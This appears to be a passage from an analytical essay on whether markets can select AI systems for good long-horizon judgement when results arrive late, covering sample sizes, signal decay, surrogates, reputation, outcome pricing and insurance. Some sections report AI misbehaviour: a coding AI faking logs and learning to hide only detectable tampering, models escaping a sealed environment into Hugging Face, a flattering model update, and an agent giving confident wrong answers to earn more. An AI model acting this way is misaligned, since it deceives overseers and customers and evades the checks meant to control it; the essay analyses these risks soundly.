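Some work is hard to grade even when it's finished. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas the verdict a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR used few such tasks, and its Matt Putz expects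 trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell good research ideas from weaker ones. Each of its 92 questions shows two AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

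With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guessed would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A score of 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly under 50% doesn't mean a model has bad taste. But if this ability were growing as fast as METR's time horizon, even a test this small should have detected the growth between August and November.

*TASTE* compares models with experts' opinions of the proposals, not with how the research turned out, so a model could match the experts perfectly and share all their mistakes. None of the measures so far scores an AI's decisions against results that took years to arrive.

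### Whether long-range planning is worth much

If skill at long-range planning adds little, it hardly matters whether markets select for it. Barak and Edelman argue something close to this in the essay that opened the discussion of slow feedback. They compare an AI that pursues long-term goals with people who have short-term AI tools, which they consider fairer than comparing it with people on their own. The tools would write code, design machines and analyse data for people too, so the AI's only remaining advantage would be better judgement about the distant future. Barak and Edelman think this advantage is small because the world is too unpredictable. As evidence that raw intelligence isn't decisive in such work, they point out that chief executives don't have the very highest scores on cognitive tests.

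Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that AI will have its comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions, but called the point about chief executives the weakest part of the essay. He argued that competent executives are quite intelligent, even if they aren't at the extreme. Cognitive abilities are only modestly correlated with one another, so the best executive needn't have the best test score. Experience also matters a lot, and firms don't always appoint the best candidate. Executives' high pay and ability to move between companies suggest, if anything, that their skill has large effects. His criticism seems right, because the test scores show only that intelligence isn't the only thing that makes a good executive, which doesn't imply that better long-term planning would be worth little.

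Christiano's main objection is that if trainers respond to AI systems tampering with quick measures of success, as discussed earlier, by checking later, the systems could acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted long-term planners. Suppose a firm discovers that its coding AI faked logs to look good in the first hour after release, and trains against the tampering it found. The AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the firm would eventually notice, which requires it to care about what happens much later.

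Selection among systems could do the same without retraining. In Christiano's example, 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while 95% take every short-term chance to tamper. If late checks removed half the tamperers in each round, the systems with long-term goals would make up half the population after a little over four rounds.

This argument is about goals more than competence. A system can care about the distant future and still plan for it badly, and Christiano allows that such an AI might be no better than people at long-horizon work. In the later discussion, another commenter doubted that firms would tolerate the tampering for long, since it would usually hurt whoever employed the AI. Christiano accepted that the tampering would affect profits but thought firms might remove only the failures they could see.

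The example only partly supports the market argument. Late results do change which systems survive, as premise 4 requires, but they select for staying out of trouble until the check, which may be easier than doing good long-range work.

### Training or the market

Customers' choices among existing models account for little of the rapid growth in time horizons, even though it happened during a period of fierce competition. METR's chart follows the most capable models, and switching between existing models doesn't make the best one any better. In the terms of the Price equation, nearly all of the growth on the chart belongs in the transmission term, which customers can affect only by influencing what developers build next.

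Market competition probably does select for long-horizon competence. Coding agents sell well, and a company that earns most of its money from them has a strong incentive to train for longer coding jobs. But this selects for finishing checkable tasks whose results buyers get within hours.

The direct cause of the growth is better understood. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Consistent with this, agents have improved fastest on tasks that a program can grade, less on jobs that company staff hand them, and least clearly at judging research ideas. If buyers' long-run experience were driving much of the growth, one would expect more progress on skills that laboratories can't check, such as writing code that stays easy to change.

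Progress on those skills wouldn't show that the market selected for them either. The better test designs from Opus 5.5 may be a side effect of training on checkable tasks, a correlated response of the kind described earlier. Evidence of market selection would have to include a gain that such training can't explain.

One way to look for selection by users is to compare models that score about the same on short, automatically graded tasks but come from lineages with different commercial histories. Some might descend from models whose customers complained for years about unmaintainable code, and others from laboratories that had few customers. If the first group were better at keeping code maintainable, without extra training aimed at it, that would be evidence for selection by users. If the two groups did equally well, general ability would be the simpler explanation for their performance.

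A slowdown could also help show whether training or competition caused the fast growth in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and can't keep expanding so fast. If growth slows then while competition stays just as strong, training is the likelier cause of the earlier fast growth. There was no sign of a slowdown by late November 2026, and a later one could still have other causes.

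Neither comparison uses results that appear long after the work is done. To get such results, one could measure how much work people have since had to do to repair and extend code that successive models wrote in 2024, which is still in thousands of public projects. If later models' code has held up better than their scores on quick tests would predict, something other than those tests has been improving the models.

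## Whether delayed results arrive in time to select

Long-run results can affect which AI systems survive only if there are enough results to tell the systems apart (premise 3) and they arrive while buyers or developers can still act on them (premise 5). Both conditions depend on quantities that nobody has measured for long-horizon work, so the calculations here use round numbers for illustration.

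### How many results a comparison needs

Suppose 1.0% of one model's jobs eventually fail, compared with 1.2% of a rival's. A reasonable test would wrongly report a difference between equal models at most 5% of the time, and would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates, the number of independent cases it needs from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 43{,}000$$

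*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of formula. By this stricter standard, distinguishing a 52% success rate from 50% takes about 9,800 results per system instead of the 5,000 given in the first section.

A large market can easily supply 43,000 quick results. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so it gets 43,000 in about ten seconds.

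But results from the same customer tend to be alike, because a customer with messy files gets more failures from any model. If each customer supplies $m$ cases with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 1,000 cases per customer and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so each model needs about 470,000 cases from 470 customers. More cases from the same customers would barely help, since one customer's cases provide at most as much information as $1/\rho$ independent cases, which is 100 here. A model with fewer than about 430 customers could never meet this standard, however heavily they used it.

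Clustering also has large effects in real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. A test would need about nine times as many questions to offset this.

The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion about late results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source repositories, for at least five months each, and compared them in many defensible ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories found that code from Devin, a highly autonomous agent, was changed sooner than human code. When they accounted for similarities among lines from the same repository, only 3 did,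 no more than when the labels were shuffled.

Some outcomes occur only once per customer per year, such as whether a firm's accounts pass an audit. For these, detecting the difference between 1.0% and 1.2% takes 43,000 customers per model for a year, or 2,000 per model for 21 years. A large difference is much easier to detect. If one system's yearly projects succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%, about 385 customers per system are enough. So yearly outcomes could be enough to identify a much worse system, but only the most popular systems would have enough customers for a fine comparison. These figures also assume that customers stay with one model for the whole year.

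### How much of the signal survives the wait

Careful evidence about AI models already tends to be published after their successors are released. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) took the newest model named in each medical paper and measured the time from that model's release to the paper's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, mostly because 62% of trials studied a model family that its developer had discontinued.

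In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models in medicine and other fields. By 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had an identifiable successor appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would have helped little, because for about 81% of the late journal articles, the successor was already out when the journal received them.

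Suppose developers replace their models every four months and results take twelve months to arrive. By then, developers have replaced their models three times. If each model's long-horizon skill has a correlation of $r$ = 0.7 with its parent's, and the resemblance fades at the same rate each time, the correlation between the current model's skill and that of the model that produced the results is $0.7^3$, or about 0.34. A gap of 0.2 percentage points between two old models' failure rates would then predict a gap of only about 0.07 points between their current descendants.

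| Wait for the result | Replacements | Signal left if $r$ = 0.5 | if $r$ = 0.7 | if $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 12 months | 3 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 2 years | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 10 years | 30 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.04 |

Delayed results keep more of their signal when developers replace models less often. If developers replaced models once a year, one-year results would keep 70% of their signal at $r$ = 0.7, and ten-year results would keep 35% at $r$ = 0.9. With replacement every four months, $r$ would have to be about 0.98 for ten-year results to keep half their signal.

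Selection on year-old results can still be useful. In an earlier example, choosing the best of 20 systems with perfect information gave a gain of 1.87 standard deviations. With a third of the signal, the gain is 0.64. After the first year, results arrive every four months for models released a year earlier, so the market gets about 27 rounds of selection in its first ten years, compared with none if results take ten years.

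### Lineages that outlive their models

A defender of the market argument can reply that selection can still act on a lineage of models when a model is retired before its results arrive. Customers who suffered from a bad plan could avoid the developer's later models. The reply holds only if the relevant skill persists from one model to the next.

Assuming a constant $r$ may understate how much long-horizon skill persists across replacements. Suppose the skill has two equally important parts, one with a parent-child correlation of 0.9 (from lasting things like training data) and one with 0.5 (from choices the developer makes afresh each time). The overall parent-child correlation is still 0.7. But after three replacements the correlation is 0.43 instead of 0.34, and after thirty it is 0.02 instead of nearly zero, because almost all of what remains comes from the 0.9 part. *Indirect Estimators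 of Intergenerational Mobility* (2026) describes the same pattern in human families. A trait with a parent-child correlation of 0.2 fades within three generations, while one with 0.8 takes about twenty, so comparisons of distant relatives mostly reflect the persistent traits.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that inheritance faded in this uneven way. In each of three lineages, they applied the subliminal-learning procedure described earlier ten times in a row, each time training a fresh copy of the same small model on its predecessor's number sequences. The first model, trained to prefer owls, mentioned them in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its immediate successors mentioned owls in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average.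 If each had kept only 56%, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in 0.3% of answers.

A fondness for owls is very different from business planning, and the rate at which models mention owls doesn't measure the correlation between parent and child. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because the first model in each produced plenty of usable data. A separate lineage whose first model produced very little usable data did not pass on the trait.

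*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives the reply a formal basis. In its model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each one gets. A system's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", roughly the average growth rate of its descendants over many generations. For example, suppose system A grows by a factor of 1.5 in its first generation but its descendants don't grow at all, while system B doesn't grow in its first generation but its descendants grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation. B's line is larger from the fourth generation on.

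Average fitness doesn't have to rise in Harris's model, but it reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness here means whatever people reward in each generation, so if nobody ever rewards ten-year results, they don't count toward the lineage exponent, however long the lineage lasts.

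Someone must therefore hold a current model's developer responsible for the results of its earlier models. Companies are easier to hold responsible than models because AI companies rarely disappear, but a company can change its methods completely in ten years.

### Who or what deserves the credit

Even a result that arrives in time may be weak evidence of the model's ability, because it also depends on other things, such as the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold built for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one.

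*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tried to separate the contributions of models and scaffolds using 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the two effects. In the 35 runs where several models shared several scaffolds, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%, though the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A market mostly produces data in which each model appears with only one scaffold, because each firm tends to sell one combination.

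Users also adapt to new models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) separated the users' contribution from the model's in an experiment with two image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 showed how much of the gain came from the model. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did better still, and this extra gain, due to the users, was a substantial share of the total. The method works because a computer can rerun a prompt in seconds. It can't isolate an adviser's effect on a company over ten years, because nobody can rerun those years with a different adviser.

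Comparing models also takes more data when customers make some of the decisions themselves. If customers overrule half of each model's decisions, and their own decisions are equally good whichever model they use, the gap between the models' failure rates drops from 0.2 to 0.1 percentage points. The comparison then takes about 163,000 cases per model instead of 43,000.

The problem is worse for a ten-year plan, because about 30 models would work on it if developers replaced them every four months. Suppose each model made a thirtieth of the decisions and the best system's plans succeeded 2 points more often than average. Each model would contribute 0.07 points to that gap, and detecting its contribution would take nearly nine million firms per model. If the firm stayed with one developer throughout, the whole gap could be attributed to that developer's models, and about 9,800 firms would be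 enough. That is still a lot of firms, but the smaller number is another reason to judge developers instead of models.

More data doesn't correct for customers who differ from the start. If well-run firms prefer one system, its plans will succeed more often even when its advice is worse. Assigning systems to firms at random would solve this, but a firm making a decision that matters for ten years will want to choose its own adviser.

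#### Using logs to find the cause later

Logs could help by recording which model, user or tool made each decision. Version-control systems already do this for software by storing every change and its author. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) used these records to track code in 182 repositories. Code written by agents didn't need more maintenance overall than code written by people, but it needed more corrections. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the result about corrections depended on how they classified the reasons for each change.

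Such records can also be wrong about who made a change. In an audit of 325 changes attributed to agents, the agent alone made the substantive edits in 67%, an agent and a person both made some in 22%, and a person made them in 6%.

Finding the decision that caused a failure is harder still. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares methods for reading the logs of AI agents working together. All the methods identified the responsible agent much more often than the decisive step, and longer logs usually make the cause more ambiguous. But AI can reduce the work of reading records. In Rahman and colleagues' study, language models' labels for why code had changed matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other, and much better than labels from keyword rules did.

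Logs work only if firms record the exact model version, keep the record until the outcome is known, and connect the two. That doesn't always happen even in medicine, where half of the randomised trials that named a model didn't specify its version. Logs also don't shorten the wait for the outcome. At best they show which retired model was at fault, so they help selection only if that model's descendants are still similar to it.

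### Early signs of late results

Online companies face a smaller version of the same problem. They usually test a change for days or weeks, but want to know its effect months later. Many use surrogates, which are early measures that predict a later outcome. A surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction. The company uses past data to learn how early measures, such as visits in the first two weeks, predict the later outcome. It then runs a short experiment, predicts the later outcome for each user, and compares the average prediction for users with and without the change.

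*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. The first is that nothing else affects both which users got the change and how they turned out, which random assignment ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that once we know a user's early measures, knowing whether the user got the change tells us nothing more about the late outcome:

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

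Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $A$ the change, $S$ the early measures and $X$ the user's earlier characteristics. The third, comparability, is that early measures predict late outcomes in the new experiment as they did in the past data.

Surrogacy would fail for AI business plans if two plans produced the same first-year profit, but one achieved it by neglecting repairs. Comparability would fail if the past data came from human managers whose early profits usually reflected sound decisions, while the AI had learned to produce early profits in other ways. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that comparability can fail even in ordinary online experiments, because the link between early and late outcomes may vary a lot between data sets. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure but damages the late outcome. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife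 Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this can happen when a hidden factor influences both, making the early measure look more important than it is.

Surrogates work fairly well over short periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used a surrogate index based on the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments to predict the results after 63 days. The predicted and actual conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. Agreement was also easier to reach because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Of the changes that the index would have led to approval, 79% were successes at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. They included 65%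 of all the successes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that running more short tests is probably better than waiting.

Early results are more useful for predicting the late outcome than as targets to maximize. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index that predicted long-term revenue from more than a month of data gave nearly the same estimated effect as actual revenue over 18 months. But targeting customers to maximize revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than existing practice.

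*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. They agreed that changes that help at first and harm later are rare, but more common when they affect the quality of content. For instance, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Flattering or overconfident advice from an AI could easily follow the same pattern.

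Surrogates also become less reliable once platforms optimize for them. If users who return after seven days tend to stay, a platform might send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the return rate without making anyone more loyal. The experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking a surrogate.

For AI models, an early sign can be better than the real result because fewer replacements have happened by the time it appears. If the sign appears after one replacement and has a correlation of $c$ with the late result, its signal is $c \times r$, compared with $r^3$ for waiting a year. With $r$ = 0.7, the early sign is better if $c$ is above 0.49. Compared with a ten-year wait, it is better for any $c$ above 0.05, even if $r$ is 0.9. But learning $c$ requires waiting for at least some late results, and by then developers may have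 trained their models on the sign.

Buyers don't have to wait for every adopter's results. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that users usually join an experiment gradually, so at any moment the delayed outcome is known for the earliest users and only early signs exist for the rest. Later buyers could likewise use results from the first firms to adopt an AI planner, if those firms are similar enough to them and share their results.

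### Skill that carries over from short tasks

The market may not need late results at all if long-horizon competence rises as a correlated response to selection for quick tasks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of capability and finds that it explains 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). This shows that skill carries over from short tasks to long ones, but not that it carries over to tasks with late results. METR's tasks, though long, can be judged quickly.

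Forecasting comes closer to the question. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, and asked what would happen 30 to 210 turns later. They then continued the game to get the answers without waiting years. The study compared 31 models' accuracy on yes/no questions with their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) made the same comparison for 28 models' forecasts of numbers, such as how much money a civilization would have.

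| Kind of forecast | Correlation with capability, 30 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | +0.63 | +0.56 |
| Numerical | +0.67 | −0.42 |

On yes/no questions, more capable models did better however far ahead they forecast, though the correlation between capability and performance fell to 0.29 at 150 turns. When forecasting numbers, they did better in the short run and worse in the long run. If a quantity had been growing, more capable models expected larger possible gains, which badly hurt their performance when the growth ended in a crash. The negative long-run correlation is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02), simple programs control the game's civilizations, and forecasting is only part of planning. Still, a firm deciding how large a factory to build needs a numerical forecast, and the model that does best on quick tests may not provide a good one.

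The argument from general skill therefore holds only if quick and long-horizon performance are positively correlated for the particular kind of work. If that correlation were 0.5, choosing the best of 20 models on quick tasks would improve long-horizon skill by 0.94 standard deviations, more than the 0.64 from using year-old results. If it were −0.42, the same choice would lower long-horizon skill by 0.79 standard deviations.

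## How delayed results get back to buyers

When skill on quick tasks doesn't reliably predict long-run results, buyers need the long-run results themselves. Those results affect which AI systems sell only if someone records them, connects them to a particular system and acts on them. Reputation, payment by result, insurance and liability, and outside reporting can each help with part of this.

### Reputation

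Customers hurt by a retired model can avoid the same developer's later models and warn other firms. A developer that expects this has a reason to care about results that will appear after a model is retired.

A developer has less reason to prevent a failure if the resulting loss would come later or if customers might not know who was at fault. Suppose a failure would cost a developer $10 million in lost profit, and the developer discounts future money at 20% a year. A loss eighteen months away counts as $7.6 million today, and one ten years away as $1.6 million. If customers trace only one such failure in ten to the developer, the figures fall to $760,000 and $160,000. A developer that could save $200,000 by skipping the tests that would prevent the failure would still run them if the loss were eighteen months away, but not if it were ten years away.

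Incidents so far have had little visible effect on customers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenRouter's discount on two OpenAI models began six days after that acknowledgement. Daily use of OpenAI's Sol, which stayed at full price, was about 10% higher during the offer than before it. The comparison is crude because the earlier period may include some days after the news, but it shows no sign that customers rushed to leave. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and it still took more than 60% of spending on Vercel's gateway up to July 2026.

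In both cases the people harmed were outsiders, so paying customers had little reason to switch. Neither case shows what customers would do if a developer's advice cost them money.

Reputation can act within days, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. In principle it lasts as long as the company survives and its customers remember, but OpenAI only began selling access to its language models in 2020, so it has no ten-year record. Reputation can reward good work as well as punish failure, but people who recommend a system mostly describe what they noticed in the first few weeks. A developer known for excellent coding agents may also win customers for business advice that nobody has checked, because it sells both under the same name.

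### Payment by result

If a seller earns money only when its AI succeeds, weaker systems earn less even if buyers never compare them. The clearest examples are in customer service. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom also charges when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period.

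Its competitor Zendesk waits 72 hours. If the customer hasn't followed up by then, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent dealt with the request. Under the pricing introduced in May 2026, conversations that fail this check don't count against the buyer's allowance.

Suppose a careful agent gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and hands the other 40 to people. On Intercom's terms it earns $59.40. A bolder agent answers the same 60 correctly, gives convincing wrong answers to 20 more and hands over the rest. It earns $79.20, or $74.25 if five of the 20 misled customers return to the same conversation. Even then, it earns 25% more than the careful agent for worse work. Zendesk's check evaluates the text of the conversation, so it might catch an answer that ignored the question but could miss a wrong answer that sounds right.

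Sellers also define what counts as success. On 12 March 2026 Intercom began charging for some conversations that Fin hands to a person, if the buyer has set up the procedure to end that way. A phone call counts as an outcome once the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer, and the call has ended. In sales work, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria, and $0.99 when it finds that the prospect doesn't. The buyer chooses the criteria, but Intercom earns more if Fin applies them loosely, whether or not the prospects buy anything.

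These contracts cover delays from a few seconds to three days. Intercom's deduction has no stated time limit, but it depends on the customer going back to the old conversation. Payment by result rewards competence more directly than insurance or audits do, but only the competence that the contract measures. A contract could instead base payment on refunds or repeat sales a year later. The seller would then wait a year for its money, and the amount would depend partly on how the buyer had run its business.

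### Insurance and liability

Insurance could bring delayed results to buyers who never study them. An insurer receives claims from thousands of firms. If one AI system causes more losses than another, the insurer can charge firms that use it more, and the next buyer sees the difference in premiums before choosing.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has started to build something like this. Fortune (2025) describes its plan to audit AI agents and offer better insurance terms for those that pass, much as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags. ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents, was the first company with an active policy backed by AIUC's standard. But at first, such prices can reflect only how an agent does in tests, because the losses haven't happened yet. Munich Re's aiSure relies on measured performance instead, and pays out when a system's accuracy falls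 below a level that the insurer and customer agreed on in advance.

Much of the industry is instead moving toward excluding AI risks. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI using standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to reporting that CSIS cites. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the new clauses. Exclusions don't help buyers choose between systems, because they apply regardless of a system's quality.

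To price each model separately, an insurer would need to know which version every customer ran, how often it caused losses and how large they were, but few insurers ask for this information. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* finds no public demonstration that any measure of an AI system's quality predicts losses well enough to set a price. Losses also range from 812 Canadian dollars for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers do have some claims to learn from. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year.

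Even good records might have little effect on which model buyers choose. As calculated earlier, an insurer would need about 43,000 customers per model to distinguish a yearly claim rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%. Even if the insurer knew the true rates, with an average claim of $50,000 the fair premiums would differ by only $100 a year, far less than many firms could save by choosing a cheaper model.

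Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded, in research cited by CSIS, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security. AI insurance could likewise become a large business without favouring better AI.

Liability law can make the seller pay directly, but contracts limit how much. Standard terms usually cap the seller's liability at 12 months of fees and don't guarantee performance, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). OpenAI's terms count the fees from the 12 months before the event that caused the claim, so a customer that left more than a year before that event could recover nothing. The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and generally allow claims for ten years after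 a product goes on sale, but they protect individuals and don't cover a firm's business losses.

Claims can arrive within days or after many years. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims filed while it is in force, whereas an "occurrence" policy covers harm that happened during its term, even if the claim comes much later. Both kinds penalize only failures that someone can prove, so a firm has nothing to claim for if its AI-written strategy earned half of what a better one would have.

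### Incident reports, audits and embedded evaluators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both deadlines start when an incident is discovered, so a report could concern a model released years earlier.

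However, the California law covers only extreme cases, not bad business advice. Examples include a death after a developer loses control of a model, or a single event that seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The state will also publish the reports only as anonymous summaries, so a buyer couldn't connect an incident to a particular system. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers. If someone discovers a problem just after one audit, the next could be a year away.

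Evaluators inside a company can see more than outsiders can. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. METR published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know that they can't check much of the reasoning.

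OpenAI has also loosened its terms. In 2025 it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications before release (OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). In November 2026 it announced pilots with four organisations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than what he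 promised.

Embedded evaluators who visit for six weeks or four months can't see how a year-long project turns out, although those with access to old records could look back. So far they are mostly studying other questions, such as whether models deceive people or undermine the controls on them. A favourable report might win a developer customers, but those customers wouldn't learn from it whose long-range advice had worked. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it.

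CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the system American aviation uses to collect safety reports. If the database recorded model versions and ordinary business losses, insurers and buyers could use it.

### A defect that surfaces after eighteen months

Suppose a furniture shop pays $0.99 for each conversation that an AI agent resolves, and the agent resolves 20,000 in four months. In 400 of them, it wrongly says that the warranty covers water damage. The answers sound right, so the customers leave satisfied. Eighteen months later, after the developer has replaced the model four times, those customers file claims, and the shop honours the agent's promise, paying $500 per claim, or $200,000 in total.

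| | When the agent gives the answers | When the claims arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The shop is pleased and recommends the agent | The shop complains and may switch, and other buyers may hear about it |
| Payment by result | The seller earns $396 for the wrong answers | The seller returns at most $396, and only if customers reopen their old conversations |
| Insurance and liability | Nobody makes a claim, so premiums don't change | The seller owes at most a year's fees, about $59,400, and a specialist policy might cover the rest |
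| Reports and audits | Nobody notices anything to report | The loss is far too small for a state report, and evaluators are looking for other problems |

Payment by result favours the defective agent at first and then barely corrects the mistake. An insurer might raise the shop's premium at the next renewal, but this would steer other buyers away from the agent only if the insurer had recorded that the shop used it. If 50 shops using the same agent made similar claims in the same month, the insurer would be much more likely to notice the pattern. A performance policy might pay nothing, since an agent wrong in 2% of conversations could still meet the agreed standard.

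Reputation probably has the largest effect here, because the shop has lost $200,000 and knows whom to blame. If the seller kept the conversations, it can also put the same 400 questions to its current model in a few minutes, and to every later model before release. This turns the late result into a quick test, so the eighteen-month wait happens only once. It wouldn't work for a ten-year business plan, because finding out whether the new model's plan succeeds would take another ten years.
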